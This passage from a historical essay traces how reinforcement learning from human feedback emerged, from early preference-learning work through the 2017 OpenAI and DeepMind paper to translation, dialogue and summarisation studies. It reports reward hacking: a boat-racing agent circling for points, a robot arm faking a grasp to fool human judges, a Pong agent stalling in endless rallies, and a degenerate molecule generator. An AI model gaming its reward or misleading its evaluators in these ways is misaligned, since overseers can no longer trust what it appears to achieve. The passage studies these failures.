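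Short clips are easier to judge, and by 2014 Akrour and colleagues accepted that long demonstrations made ranking errors more likely. They replied that Wilson's group at Oregon needed to know in advance which starting states were worth showing. The Oregon method also had no reward function. Wilson's group tried to recover a policy the expert already had in mind, whereas a learned reward lets an agent find something the expert had not thought of. The 2017 method combined the Oregon group's short clips with a learned reward.

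A group around Christian Daniel and Jan Peters, based mainly in Darmstadt, used numerical ratings instead of comparisons. In *Active Reward Learning* (2014), a person rated a robot's attempts at a task such as grasping an object. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the uncertainty of its predictions, learned to predict these ratings. The algorithm requested a new rating only when it estimated that one would be useful, and otherwise used the Gaussian process as a reward model to train the robot's policy. A rating carries more information than a comparison, but Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2017), doubted whether people could convey the extra information reliably.

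Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, published *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* in 2017, independently of the OpenAI and DeepMind paper. People compared two short trajectories of a simulated car, and the algorithm fitted a reward function to their choices. It constructed each pair so that either answer would rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible. The reward was a weighted sum of a few features chosen by the researchers, such as the car's speed and its distance from other cars. The OpenAI and DeepMind paper, published the same year, also fitted rewards to human comparisons of short clips, but it used deep networks.

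### What held the line back

In a preliminary survey of 2013, Wirth and Fürnkranz wrote that it was still unclear what exactly preference learning was. In the full survey of 2017, Wirth and colleagues found that the field still lacked a coherent framework and that most papers did not state the assumptions their methods relied on. They first submitted the survey in December 2016, so it largely describes the field before the OpenAI and DeepMind paper, though the final version lists that paper in a table of loss functions, next to Akrour's.

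According to the survey, comparisons of trajectories were the most widely used kind of feedback and arguably the least demanding for the expert. But the algorithm must work out which moments in a trajectory led to the preference, and the survey reported that no known algorithm could handle trajectories with different starting points. Most methods that learned a utility function used a weighted sum of features.

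The experiments were small, and people rarely did the judging.

| Work | Task | Judgements needed | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference-based policy learning, 2011 | Crossing a maze | 39 | A fixed rule |
| APRIL, 2012 | Mountain Car, cancer treatment | 15 | A fixed rule |
| Wilson and colleagues, 2012 | Mountain Car | 50 | A program that knew a good policy |
| E-puck experiment, 2013 | Driving up to another robot | about 6 | A person |
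| Programming by Feedback, 2014 | Balancing a bicycle | 15 | A rule with simulated mistakes |

Computing power did not limit these experiments. Most runs of Programming by Feedback took less than a minute on an ordinary processor, and those with the Nao robot took ten minutes. A faster machine would not have helped much with harder tasks, because the methods had no good way to describe them. In 2011 the Paris team introduced a way to group sensor readings automatically, but the number of states it produces grows exponentially as the readings become more varied or the grouping finer. This is manageable with eight infrared sensors but impractical with the screen of a video game. The alternative was to choose the features by hand, as the Paris team did for the e-puck's camera.

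Work from this period already contained several ideas that later appeared in RLHF. In 2011 Akrour and colleagues suspected that an expert might be reacting to a fragment of a demonstration, and Wilson's group showed fragments a year later. *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann, 2016) came closer still to the later method. Unlike many earlier methods, its method did not need a model of how the environment responds to actions. It fitted a utility function to comparisons, partly with the same logistic curve as the Bradley–Terry model, and trained a policy on the result. It also limited the KL divergence between each new policy and the previous one, a constraint related to the later KL penalty. But the utility function was still a weighted sum of fixed features, and a hidden reward function supplied the preferences.

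Deep reinforcement learning is therefore the most likely missing piece. A deep network can learn its own features from raw images, so it needs neither the hand-made description nor the weighted sum. DeepMind had shown by 2015 that such networks could learn to play Atari games from the screen and the score, so the method had been available for only about two years when the 2017 paper appeared.

Using deep networks went against the earlier researchers' aim of needing as few expert judgements as possible. In slides for a 2024 talk, *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback*, Akrour wrote that current deep methods need more than 500 judgements, orders of magnitude more than older methods that choose their questions actively. APRIL and its successor also searched for a new policy after every answer, which is slow and unreliable with deep networks. Akrour described the simpler selection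 of clips in the 2017 paper as one of the concessions needed to reach the larger scale.

So the change required a group with access to deep reinforcement learning and a willingness to pay for hundreds of judgements. Most of the leading experts on learning from comparisons were not in that position. Akrour had left Paris for Darmstadt, where by his own account he spent more than six years working mainly on robotics and a different problem in reinforcement learning.

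## The 2017 paper by OpenAI and DeepMind

OpenAI and DeepMind both specialised in deep reinforcement learning in 2017, and both employed researchers to work on the safety of future AI systems. Three people from each organisation wrote "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", published in June of that year. The Paris group had wanted a practical way to program robots, while the OpenAI authors worried that people might eventually build very capable AI systems without knowing how to give them the right goals.

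### Why a safety team took up human feedback

Paul Christiano first wrote about the subject in 2015, as a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley. He thought the simplest plausible way to make AI systems do what people want was to have people rate the systems' actions by their likely consequences, and to train the systems to take highly rated actions. He expected simple versions of this to have problems, because consequences are hard to judge and a capable system could do serious damage before anyone corrected it. But the remedies he considered, such as giving the human judges AI assistants, also required systems that could learn from scarce and expensive judgements.

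*Efficient feedback*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, described a difficulty that also arose in the 2017 experiments. A set of labelled photographs can train many image classifiers, but judgements of one system's behaviour are harder to reuse, because another system will behave differently and encounter different situations.

The Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from AI, recommended a $50,000 grant for a related project by Paul Christiano. In the project summary, published in *AI Researcher Paul Christiano* (Kumar, 2016), Christiano wrote that a system acting on its own may pursue the wrong goal, but that human control over every decision becomes more limiting and expensive as AI improves. He proposed to study approaches between the two.

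In *Scalable AI control*, a set of slides from January 2017, Christiano (2017) argued that safety researchers should aim to produce aligned versions of whatever AI systems actually work, meaning versions that try to do what people want. He argued that these should be nearly as efficient as the originals, since developers would otherwise be tempted to skimp on alignment. A method that worked only on small problems with hand-made features would not have met that standard.

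Dario Amodei, who became Christiano's manager at OpenAI, had trained as a physicist and worked on speech recognition. In an interview with Wiblin (2017), *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, he said he had found the existing discussion of AI safety too abstract to act on. He wanted to find problems that would matter for very capable systems but already occurred in simple ones, so that researchers could test solutions straight away.

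Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) with Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt, John Schulman and Dan Mané. Two of the problems it describes led to the 2017 paper. One was reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. Amodei's example was a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. An agent trained to maximize points found a small lagoon full of targets and circled there without finishing the race.

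The other problem was scalable oversight. A person may know what they want from a system and still not have time to judge everything it does. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggested studying agents that receive an evaluation for only a small fraction of their decisions, using very simple tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. If the agents learned from few enough evaluations, a person could supply the rewards directly.

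According to Christiano's later account, most machine learning researchers he had spoken to before 2017 considered training on expensive human evaluations impractical, as did many people who worked on alignment. When he started full-time at OpenAI that year, he considered a version of the project with synthetic feedback, in which a program would answer in place of a person. This would have been enough to show that an agent could learn from a practical number of answers, but Amodei convinced him that using people from the start would be more persuasive.

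The advice affected what the paper could show. The researchers kept synthetic feedback as a comparison, and in some tasks feedback from real people worked noticeably better or worse than the program's. The backflip, the paper's best-known result, had no built-in score that a program could have used to generate feedback.

Amodei told Wiblin that the paper was also meant to show colleagues at OpenAI that concrete safety work was already possible, which many of them doubted. Some accepted it as an example, while others saw ordinary machine learning with no clear connection to far more capable systems. According to *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), a summary of a talk with him that July, he cared about the machine learning itself because research had made much more progress on prediction and action than on specifying complex goals. He thought it would be dangerous if very capable systems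 arrived while the field was still inexperienced at specifying goals.

### Who did the work and who paid for it

The paper has no statement of who contributed what. Christiano is the first author and Amodei the last, and Christiano's account places the origin of the project at OpenAI. OpenAI's Tom Brown seems to have helped run the labelling, since the instructions told contractors who ran out of clips to "ping @tom on slack". (Brown had moved to Google Brain by the time of the conference version, where Christiano and colleagues note that he did the work while at OpenAI.)

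The other three authors, Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg, worked at DeepMind, which Legg had co-founded. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) calls the joint paper the first result of a continuing collaboration on technical safety, but does not say who contributed what. In 2016, Leike and three co-authors had published a paper on a related problem, in which agents incur a penalty for observing their rewards. The joint paper cites it as a better guide to choosing questions than the method the team used. DeepMind's earlier research supplied much of the Atari set-up, including the design of the policy network and the learning algorithm, but these were already public, so OpenAI could have used them without a partnership.

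The record therefore supports the view that OpenAI began the project, but it does not establish how much DeepMind contributed. Leike's place as second author suggests a substantial role.

In March 2017, three months before the paper, the foundation Open Philanthropy announced a grant of $30 million to OpenAI over three years. OpenAI, then a nonprofit with about 55 staff, had asked about money for safety research, and the foundation responded by proposing general support. The foundation's director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) states that the foundation expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the money.

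Amodei and Christiano were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Amodei had also sat on the review panel for a round of Future of Life Institute grants that Open Philanthropy helped fund.

There is little reason to think the 2017 paper depended on the grant. The money was not tied to any project, Amodei and Christiano were already at OpenAI or about to start, and the authors thanked only OpenAI and DeepMind. The experiments were also cheap. Karnofsky did intend to encourage alignment research at OpenAI, so the grant is more likely to have helped the larger and longer projects that followed.

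### How the algorithm works

The method consists of three processes that run at the same time:

1. The policy acts in a game or simulation, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more predicted reward.
2. The system picks pairs of short clips from this behaviour and sends them to a person, who chooses the better one.
3. The reward model trains on all the choices it has received and supplies the predicted rewards for the first process.

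None of the three processes has to wait for the others. The agent can keep practising while the person compares clips, and it needs far more practice than anyone could watch. In the Atari experiments, a run lasted 50 million time steps, or more than 900 hours of play at the speed of the clips. A person compared 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips, a total of 275,000 steps, or about half a percent of the run.

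The person can also call a tie or answer "can't tell". A tie trains the reward model to give both clips an equal chance of being preferred, and the system discards pairs that the person can't judge.

The reward model learns from these answers with the Bradley–Terry formula, adjusted for the 10 percent of answers that Christiano and colleagues assumed to be random. If r₁ and r₂ are the summed rewards of the two clips, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first becomes

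P = 0.9 × σ(r₁ − r₂) + 0.05

The probability now stays between 5 and 95 percent, however large the gap between the scores. If the reward model scores the first clip 10 points higher and a contractor clicks on the second by mistake, the loss under the ordinary formula would be about 10, and this one mistake would strongly affect the model. With the change, the loss is about 3.

The team trained three reward models, each on a different random sample of the answers, then put their predictions on the same scale and averaged them. They also held back about 37 percent of the answers from each model to check for overfitting, where a model memorises its training data and predicts new cases badly.

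The system also uses the three models to choose which pairs of clips to show the person. It draws ten times as many pairs as it needs and selects those on which the models' predictions differ most. Suppose the three models give the left clip a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of being preferred in one pair, and all give it 50 percent in another. The average is the same, but in the second pair all three models predict that the clips are about equally good. The system selects the first pair, because the person's answer will contradict at least one model's prediction.

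People made more comparisons early in training than later. For the Atari games, the system collected 500 comparisons before the agent had learned anything, so that the agent wouldn't start by optimizing a meaningless reward. The rate then fell in proportion to 5 / (T + 5), where T is the number of frames so far in millions. It was half the initial rate after 5 million frames and a tenth after 45 million. The Atari reward model trained only on the latest 3,000 comparisons, which kept its training data relevant to the agent's current behavior.

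Any reinforcement learning algorithm can in principle train the policy, but the reward changes as the reward model learns, so the team chose methods that had coped with changing rewards before. For Atari they used advantage actor-critic (A2C), which estimates how much reward to expect in each situation and makes actions more likely if they turn out better than expected. For the robots they used trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how much the policy can change in one update. TRPO can settle too early on one way of behaving when the reward keeps changing, so the team added a bonus for keeping some randomness in the agent's actions. Schulman, a co-author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, was the lead author of the paper on TRPO, a forerunner of PPO.

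The researchers also had to remove clues about the goal. An episode normally ends when a simulated robot falls over, and an agent can learn from this alone that falling is bad. The researchers replaced these endings with penalties that the agent had to learn about like any other reward. They also hid the score in every Atari game behind a black rectangle.

### Results on robots and Atari games

Most of the experiments used tasks whose true reward was known, so the researchers could compare three versions of each agent: one trained on human answers, one on synthetic answers that always favoured the clip with the higher true reward, and one on the true reward itself. The first two versions had no direct access to the true reward.

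The eight robot tasks ranged from balancing a pendulum to making a four-legged "ant" walk. With 700 comparisons, the agents nearly matched those trained on the true reward, although their progress was less stable. On most tasks, human answers were 50% to 100% as efficient as synthetic ones. Human answers were clearly better on the ant task, apparently because people had been instructed to prefer an upright robot. The true reward also contained a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful.

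Agents trained with 1,400 synthetic answers did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it also gives credit for behaviour that usually leads to success. An anonymous reviewer was unconvinced and asked for a more rigorous analysis, since the synthetic answers came from the true reward and should have contained less information than it did. Another reviewer suspected that people judge how promising a situation looks as well as the reward in the clip, which would explain why human answers sometimes help more than the score.

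The seven Atari games were harder. The human-trained agents learned from 5,500 comparisons, and results varied a lot from game to game.

| Game | Result compared with training on the true score |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | Synthetic answers matched it or came close with only 3,300 comparisons |
| Seaquest | Synthetic answers came near it eventually, but more slowly |
| Qbert | Synthetic answers came near it eventually; with human answers the agent never beat the first level |
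| Space Invaders, Breakout | Synthetic answers never matched it, though the agents improved substantially |
| Enduro | Human answers beat it; synthetic answers struggled |

On most games, training on human answers worked about as well as training on the same number of synthetic ones, or slightly worse, and often about as well as training on 40 percent fewer synthetic answers. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" attributes this to mistakes, disagreements between contractors and the uneven pace at which contractors worked. Short clips of Qbert may also be confusing. In Enduro, a driving game, an agent that acts at random rarely overtakes anyone, so it hardly ever earns points. The contractors rewarded any progress towards overtaking, which gave the agent something to learn from much earlier.

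The two organisations described the weaker results differently. Leike and colleagues wrote that the system "failed to work at all" in a couple of games such as Qbert and Breakout. The paper reports that the Breakout agent scored 20, or 50 with enough labels, but these figures come from synthetic answers.

The curves for synthetic answers and the true reward are averages of several runs, five for the robots and three for Atari, but each curve for human answers comes from a single run. Reinforcement learning results can vary a lot from one run to the next, so small differences between the human and synthetic curves mean little. Large differences, as in Enduro, are more credible because the authors can explain them.

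The contractors also received a lot of help. For the one-legged Hopper robot, they were told to prefer the clip in which its centre moved further right, and to use its height as a tiebreaker. Before judging an Atari game, they had to play it for five minutes, and the instructions listed good and bad events in each game. So the tests show that people without technical training can convey a goal that researchers have already described to them.

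### Backflips and other goals without a score

The researchers then tried goals that the environment did not score. The Hopper learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from about 900 comparisons. The comparisons took a person less than an hour, while the simulated robot gained about 70 hours of experience. A two-legged robot called the Half-Cheetah learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons. In Enduro, an agent learned from about 1,300 comparisons to drive level with other cars instead of passing them, though changes in the background disrupted this.

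OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) compared the backflip with the usual approach. The team spent two hours writing a reward function by hand:

reward = backroll × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × vel_act + 0.05 × backslide)

Here backroll measures how fast the robot rotates backwards, vel_act measures how strongly it drives its joints in the direction they are already moving, and backslide measures how fast it moves backwards. The robot trained with this formula learned to flip, but less elegantly than the one trained from comparisons. It would be hard to guess the four terms or their weights from the word "backflip", but almost anyone can see which of two clips looks more like a backflip.

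The three new behaviours, including the backflip, are the paper's best evidence for human feedback as a way to specify goals, but also its least controlled. Leike and colleagues presented the backflip as something a non-expert could teach, but according to the paper, they gave the feedback for all three behaviours themselves. They knew how the algorithm worked and may have judged in ways that suited it. Contractors gave feedback only on tasks with known goals, so no experiment tested whether a non-expert could teach a goal that had no score.

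Human judges can also be fooled. OpenAI described a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hold its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The team solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth, but first somebody had to notice the trick. An agent trained on human approval learns to look good to people, which matches the intended goal only as long as people can tell real success from apparent success.

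### What happened when the team removed parts

Christiano and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the method one at a time to find out which ones mattered. They used synthetic answers throughout, 700 for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game.

The most important failure occurred when the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training. The reward model then learned only from the behaviour of an untrained agent and had to extrapolate to everything the agent did later. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to win them, so it repeated the same rally indefinitely. Keeping the ball in play was an improvement on the untrained agent's behaviour, and nobody had compared rallies with winning shots.

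Leike and colleagues described this as reward hacking. The agent keeps exploring after the feedback stops, eventually reaches situations for which the reward model predicts too much reward, and learns to seek them out. If people continue to compare clips, they will see the strange behaviour and rank it lower. Leike and colleagues concluded that people must give feedback throughout training, as Christiano's earlier point about reusing judgements would suggest.

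The finding has held up beyond games. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind study, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated both the reward model and a language model as people's choices arrived. They reported that their algorithm made RLHF far more data-efficient, though they credited the gain to several of its features. The KL penalty on language models addresses the same weakness by keeping the policy near behaviour that the reward model was trained on.

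The results were less clear on whether comparisons are better than scores. When the team replaced the comparisons with the exact total reward of each clip, which contains more information, comparisons still worked much better on the robot tasks. Rewards in those tasks vary widely in size, so predicting them exactly is harder than predicting which of two is larger. In the Atari games, the researchers had already reduced every reward to little more than its sign, and neither method was consistently better.

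"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" used comparisons mainly because, in its authors' experience, people gave them more consistently than scores. They did not measure the difference. The tests with synthetic answers can't show whether they were right, because a program never gives inconsistent scores.

On the robot tasks, the team would have needed many more comparisons to get the same results with single frames instead of clips. Longer clips were more useful for training the reward model per comparison but less useful per frame. People needed a moment to understand even a short clip, while for longer clips the time to judge them rose roughly in line with their length. The team therefore used the shortest clips for which this relationship held, which were one to two seconds long. Contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer.

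Choosing questions by disagreement helped less than one might expect, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing at random. This part of the method was the closest to the main interest of Akrour's and Wilson's groups. The 2017 team called their version crude and left better ones to future work.

### A hundred times more comparisons

The team could choose comparisons less carefully because each one cost so little. For an Atari run, the authors estimated that renting a machine with one graphics processor for a day cost about $25. Five thousand comparisons took roughly five hours of labour, which cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. Computing and labour cost similar amounts, so the authors argued that further reductions in the number of comparisons would bring diminishing returns.

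The estimate covers one successful run and leaves out failed runs, the researchers' salaries and the work of organising contractors. Some contractors may also have earned more than the minimum wage. Even so, a university could have afforded several times $61.

Christiano and colleagues calculated that they had collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group in Paris but had used less than ten times as much human time. They saved time on each comparison by showing short clips instead of whole demonstrations.

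### Old ideas and a new scale

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" credits Akrour's group for the basic approach and Wilson's for the way of asking for feedback. It compares its choice of questions to work by Daniel and colleagues in Darmstadt. It also describes its set-up as a special case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a framework from Berkeley in which a person and a robot both pursue the person's goals, but only the person knows what they are.

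Olivier Pietquin and Bilal Piot are thanked in the acknowledgements for reading drafts. In 2016 they had co-written a paper on inferring a reward function from scores that people give to an agent's behaviour, which the 2017 paper lists among earlier work on human ratings and rankings. They knew this literature well and could have pointed out omissions, but reading a draft is weak evidence that they influenced the algorithm.

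The authors claimed scale as their contribution, describing their results as the first evidence that learning from human preferences could be scaled up economically to the best reinforcement learning systems of the time. Akrour's tasks had at most four continuous dimensions or a small number of discrete states. The 2017 robots had dozens of degrees of freedom, and the Atari agents worked directly from the screen.

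The 2017 method could also compare clips with different starting points, which no algorithm in Wirth and colleagues' survey could do. It needed this ability because putting an Atari game into an arbitrary position is inconvenient. A deep reward model makes this possible because it learns what is good about each moment and can compare moments from different parts of a game.

The reviewers for NIPS (now NeurIPS), the leading machine learning conference, disagreed on whether scale was enough. One called the method a trivial extension of existing techniques and said it had presented no major difficulties. Another considered it incremental and too similar to the 2016 method of Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann, with neural networks added. The third recommended acceptance and predicted that the paper would "get a lot of attention from the community".

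The first two reviews were not unreasonable as judgements of the algorithm. They also bear on whether the paper was necessary, since if the method was an easy extension of earlier work, another group could soon have made it. Other researchers were already extending related methods to deep networks. In 2016 Chelsea Finn and colleagues did this for inverse reinforcement learning, and Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon did it for imitation learning. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" describes itself as part of this trend.

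Christiano recalled that most researchers he spoke to had dismissed the approach as too expensive, but an afternoon's worth of contractors' time was enough to show otherwise. *Conversation with Dario Amodei* reports Amodei's view that machine learning had many more promising directions than researchers, so what got explored depended heavily on individual researchers' interests. He and Christiano were interested in this direction because of where they expected it to lead, and by mid-2017 Christiano was trying a version on language models.

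## Human feedback for translation, dialogue and summaries outside the safety teams, 2016–2020

Researchers who built translation and summarisation systems had practical reasons to want human feedback. Their systems learned by imitating human-written texts, such as professional translations, which are slow and expensive to produce. Rating a machine's translation takes much less time than writing a new one.

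The usual scores for these systems were also crude. BLEU, the standard score for translations, and ROUGE, its counterpart for summaries, both count how many words and phrases a text shares with a human-written reference. Some groups had already pretrained a network to imitate text and then used reinforcement learning to raise its BLEU score, as Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) noted in *Sequence Tutor*. So reinforcement learning on a pretrained text generator, the last stage of later RLHF, predates OpenAI and DeepMind's June 2017 paper, although the reward in these earlier systems came from a formula.

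### A penalty for leaving the pretrained model

Natasha Jaques, who was at MIT and Google Brain, wrote *Sequence Tutor* with colleagues at Google Brain, Cambridge, Montréal and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. It appeared in November 2016, seven months before the OpenAI and DeepMind paper. Google Brain, the MIT Media Lab Consortium and Canada's Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council funded the work.

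In its main experiment, the team trained a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time and retains information about earlier items, to predict the next note in 30,000 songs. The melodies it generated wandered, and 63 percent of their notes were in stretches that repeated one note too often. The team then wrote a reward function based on a composition textbook, with points for staying in key or repeating a motif. But such rules cover only part of what makes a melody pleasant, and a network trained only to satisfy them may lose what it learned from real songs.

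Jaques and colleagues therefore kept a frozen copy of the pretrained network and trained a second network to maximise

E[r(τ)] / c − KL(q ‖ p)

Here τ is a whole melody, r(τ) is its reward, q is the policy and p is the frozen copy. Multiplying everything by c gives E[r(τ)] − c × KL(q ‖ p), which is the penalised reward used in later RLHF, with c in place of β.

For a single note a in a situation s, the quantity to maximise becomes

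r(s, a) / c + log p(a|s) − log π(a|s)

The second term favours notes that have a high probability under the frozen copy of the pretrained network. The third keeps the melodies varied by discouraging the policy from putting too much probability on any one note. If the policy gives a note a probability of 0.9 and the frozen copy gives it 0.5, the two terms combine into a penalty of log(0.9 / 0.5), or about 0.59. If the frozen copy gives it only 0.01, the penalty is about 4.5. With c at 0.5, the value the team used for melodies, these penalties cancel 0.29 and 2.25 points of reward.

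*Sequence Tutor* took its mathematics from KL control, a branch of control theory. Earlier KL control methods had kept a policy close to its own previous version or to a uniform distribution, but *Sequence Tutor* kept the policy close to a network trained on data, as RLHF on language models later did.

The team tried three versions of the algorithm. In the best two, excessive repetition almost disappeared, and the share of notes belonging to a motif rose from 6 percent to about 75 percent. A network trained on the rules alone, without the penalty, drifted so far that the frozen copy gave its notes an average probability of about 0.026, roughly the same as random choice among the 38 possible actions. People on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, compared pairs of melodies and preferred those from all three versions to the pretrained network's.

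A second experiment generated molecules, written as strings of characters. The policy exploited the reward, for example by repeatedly producing the one-letter molecule "N", and the team had to add further penalties. Staying close to a pretrained model apparently did not make up for a badly specified reward.

*Sequence Tutor* combined a pretrained generator, a KL penalty and reinforcement learning. People judged only the finished melodies, so the training used no human feedback. The paper did not apply the method to text.

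### Learning from how people reply

Jaques extended the penalty to text with a group at MIT. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) trained chatbots on a fixed record of 14,232 exchanges between people and more than 40 earlier bots. The new bots could not talk to anyone during training, so they got no feedback when a strange reply was a bad one.

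This creates a problem for algorithms that estimate the future reward of each possible word. The estimates are unreliable for words that rarely occur in the record, and some will be much too high by chance. An algorithm that picks the highest estimate tends to pick these overestimates. A KL penalty keeps the bot near ordinary language, where the estimates are based on more data. RLHF uses the penalty for a similar reason.

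Bots earned points mostly for how people had replied to them: for cheerful replies, long conversations and laughter. The team measured laughter by counting each "ha" people typed. Bots also earned points for asking questions. Those without the penalty asked a question in every turn and filled each reply to the 30-token limit, often with nonsense. People who chatted with the bots rated five qualities on a seven-point scale. The bots with the penalty scored between 14.0 and 14.7 in total, and those without it between 10.6 and 11.9.

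The gain over the pretrained model, however, was much less impressive. The trained bots drew more positive reactions from people but did not get better ratings for quality. Jaques and colleagues thought their rewards covered only part of what makes a good conversation.

The MIT group cited the OpenAI and DeepMind paper as an example of explicit feedback, which they argued does not scale. Their users had instructions to vote the bot's individual replies up or down, but rarely did so. A bot trained only on these votes scored 13.0, against 15.4 for one trained on the sentiment of users' replies, though the margins of error overlap. This is a reasonable argument against relying on users to vote during a conversation. The group did not try paying people to compare replies, so it is only a weak argument against that method.

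The group had the KL penalty working on text shortly before OpenAI used it on language models that year, but it did not train a reward model on people's judgements. Its bots were recurrent networks. The researchers knew that transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, were a powerful alternative, but they preferred a design that let them treat words and whole replies separately.

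### Can people's ratings train a translator?

In July 2017, a month after the OpenAI and DeepMind paper, Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber, from the University of Maryland and Microsoft Research, described translation as a natural candidate for "reinforcement learning from human feedback". *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* (2017) did not cite the OpenAI and DeepMind paper. Kaufmann and colleagues trace the term RLHF to 2021 and 2022, but the full phrase is at least four years older. The US National Science Foundation funded the translation work, and Daumé also had an Amazon research award.

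Researchers pretrained a recurrent network on human translations, then trained it further on ratings alone, without giving it correct translations. The network received one score for each sentence it translated and learned from it through advantage actor-critic, the algorithm that OpenAI and DeepMind used for Atari.

No person gave any of the scores. To check whether a costly study with real people would be worthwhile, the team started from BLEU scores and distorted them in three ways:

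- They rounded scores, because people give stars or a thumbs up instead of exact decimals.
- They added random variation, based on human ratings of 7,200 sentences. In that data, a translation with an average score of 50 out of 100 could easily receive anything from 20 to 80.
- They made some raters harsh and others generous by raising each score s, between 0 and 1, to a power ρ. With ρ at 4, a score of 0.3 falls to about 0.008.

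With undistorted scores, one round of training raised BLEU on new sentences by 1.82 points for German to English and 0.86 for Chinese to English. The same amount of further training on human translations raised it by 1.48 and 1.18 points, so ratings were about as useful as full translations. Random variation in the scores did the most harm, but even at the level found in real ratings, it cut the average gain on the training sentences by only about 30 percent.

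The method also required many ratings. It had no reward model, so each translation needed its own rating, and one round for German used 167,000 sentences. Nguyen and colleagues hoped that platforms could collect ratings for free, and pointed out that Facebook already let users rate its translations from one to five stars.

Julia Kreutzer and colleagues tried to train a translation system on about 148,000 star ratings of some 70,000 translated product titles, collected for free on an online shopping site, but the training failed. The same methods had worked in simulations with the same kind of text, so the researchers attributed the failure to unreliable ratings. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) cites this trial as evidence that real feedback can be too noisy to learn from.

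In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) then looked for a better way to collect judgements. They worked at Heidelberg University with funding from the German Research Foundation. Sixteen students rated 800 translations on a five-point scale, and another 14 compared the same translations in 400 pairs.

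The comparisons were no more reliable than the ratings. Agreement between people was 0.23 for ratings and 0.24 for comparisons, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Some students were stricter than others, and correcting for this raised agreement on ratings to 0.28. When people judged the same item twice, they were somewhat more consistent with themselves on comparisons (0.51) than on ratings (0.40), but the difference was not statistically significant. Comparisons also lost information, since someone who called a tie could not say whether both translations were good or both were bad.

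The team trained two reward models, one to predict the ratings and one to predict the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula. They then used each to adapt a translation model, already trained on general text, to TED talks.

| Training on TED talks | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 27.0 |
| The 800 ratings used directly | 27.5 |
| Reward model fitted to comparisons | 27.8 |
| Reward model fitted to ratings | 28.1 |

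Fitting a reward model to the ratings more than doubled the gain from the same judgements, because the model could score translations that nobody had rated. Kreutzer and colleagues also adjusted how the translation model sampled words during training so that it kept to fairly likely wordings, which serves the same purpose as the KL penalty.

The researchers concluded that ratings are better than comparisons, contrary to the view of the OpenAI and DeepMind team, but their evidence is thin. To keep the reward models from memorising such a small set of judgements, they mixed in 90,000 translations scored with BLEU, which supplied about four fifths of the training batches. They also evaluated the final translations only with automatic scores, not by asking people which they preferred. Still, they fine-tuned a pretrained text generator against a reward model fitted partly to human judgements more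 than a year before OpenAI published its first results on language models.

### Summaries from comparisons

A group at the Technical University of Darmstadt started from comparisons instead. Its system, APRIL (Active Preference ReInforcement Learning), has the same name as a robot-training method from Akrour's group in Paris. Gao, Meyer and Gurevych (2018) did not cite Akrour's papers in *APRIL*, but they cited the survey by Wirth and colleagues, which covers them. They also thanked Wirth and Fürnkranz for comments, so they had a direct link to earlier preference-based reinforcement learning.

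Their system builds a summary of several news articles by selecting whole sentences. An older method needed hundreds of thousands of comparisons because it used each one once and then discarded it. APRIL splits the work into two phases:

1. It shows a user pairs of summaries, choosing those it is least certain about, and fits a Bradley–Terry model to the answers. The model describes each summary by 200 numbers that record which pairs of adjacent words it contains.
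2. It ranks possible summaries with this model and uses reinforcement learning to build one that ranks highly. The reward is the share of other summaries that rank lower, so a summary that beats 9,000 out of 10,000 earns 0.9.

The second phase needs no further answers from the user and took less than a minute on a desktop computer. With ten comparisons, APRIL did about as well as the older method did with 100, or better. But ten comparisons contain little information, and the system still gave 70 percent of the weight to a hand-written measure of quality then. When the system left that measure out, no way of choosing pairs did better than the measure alone.

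A program based on ROUGE answered all the training questions. Seven people then read the results on three topics, and all preferred APRIL's summaries to the older method's. A follow-up paper, *Preference-based Interactive Multi-Document Summarisation* (Gao, Meyer and Gurevych, 2019), switched to neural reinforcement learning and tested the system with real users, who could easily give reliable preferences.

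APRIL learned a reward model from comparisons of summaries and used it to train a policy with reinforcement learning. But it fitted a new reward model for every set of articles, so what it learned on one topic did not help with the next. It also trained each policy from scratch, without a pretrained language model.

### A reward model that works on new articles

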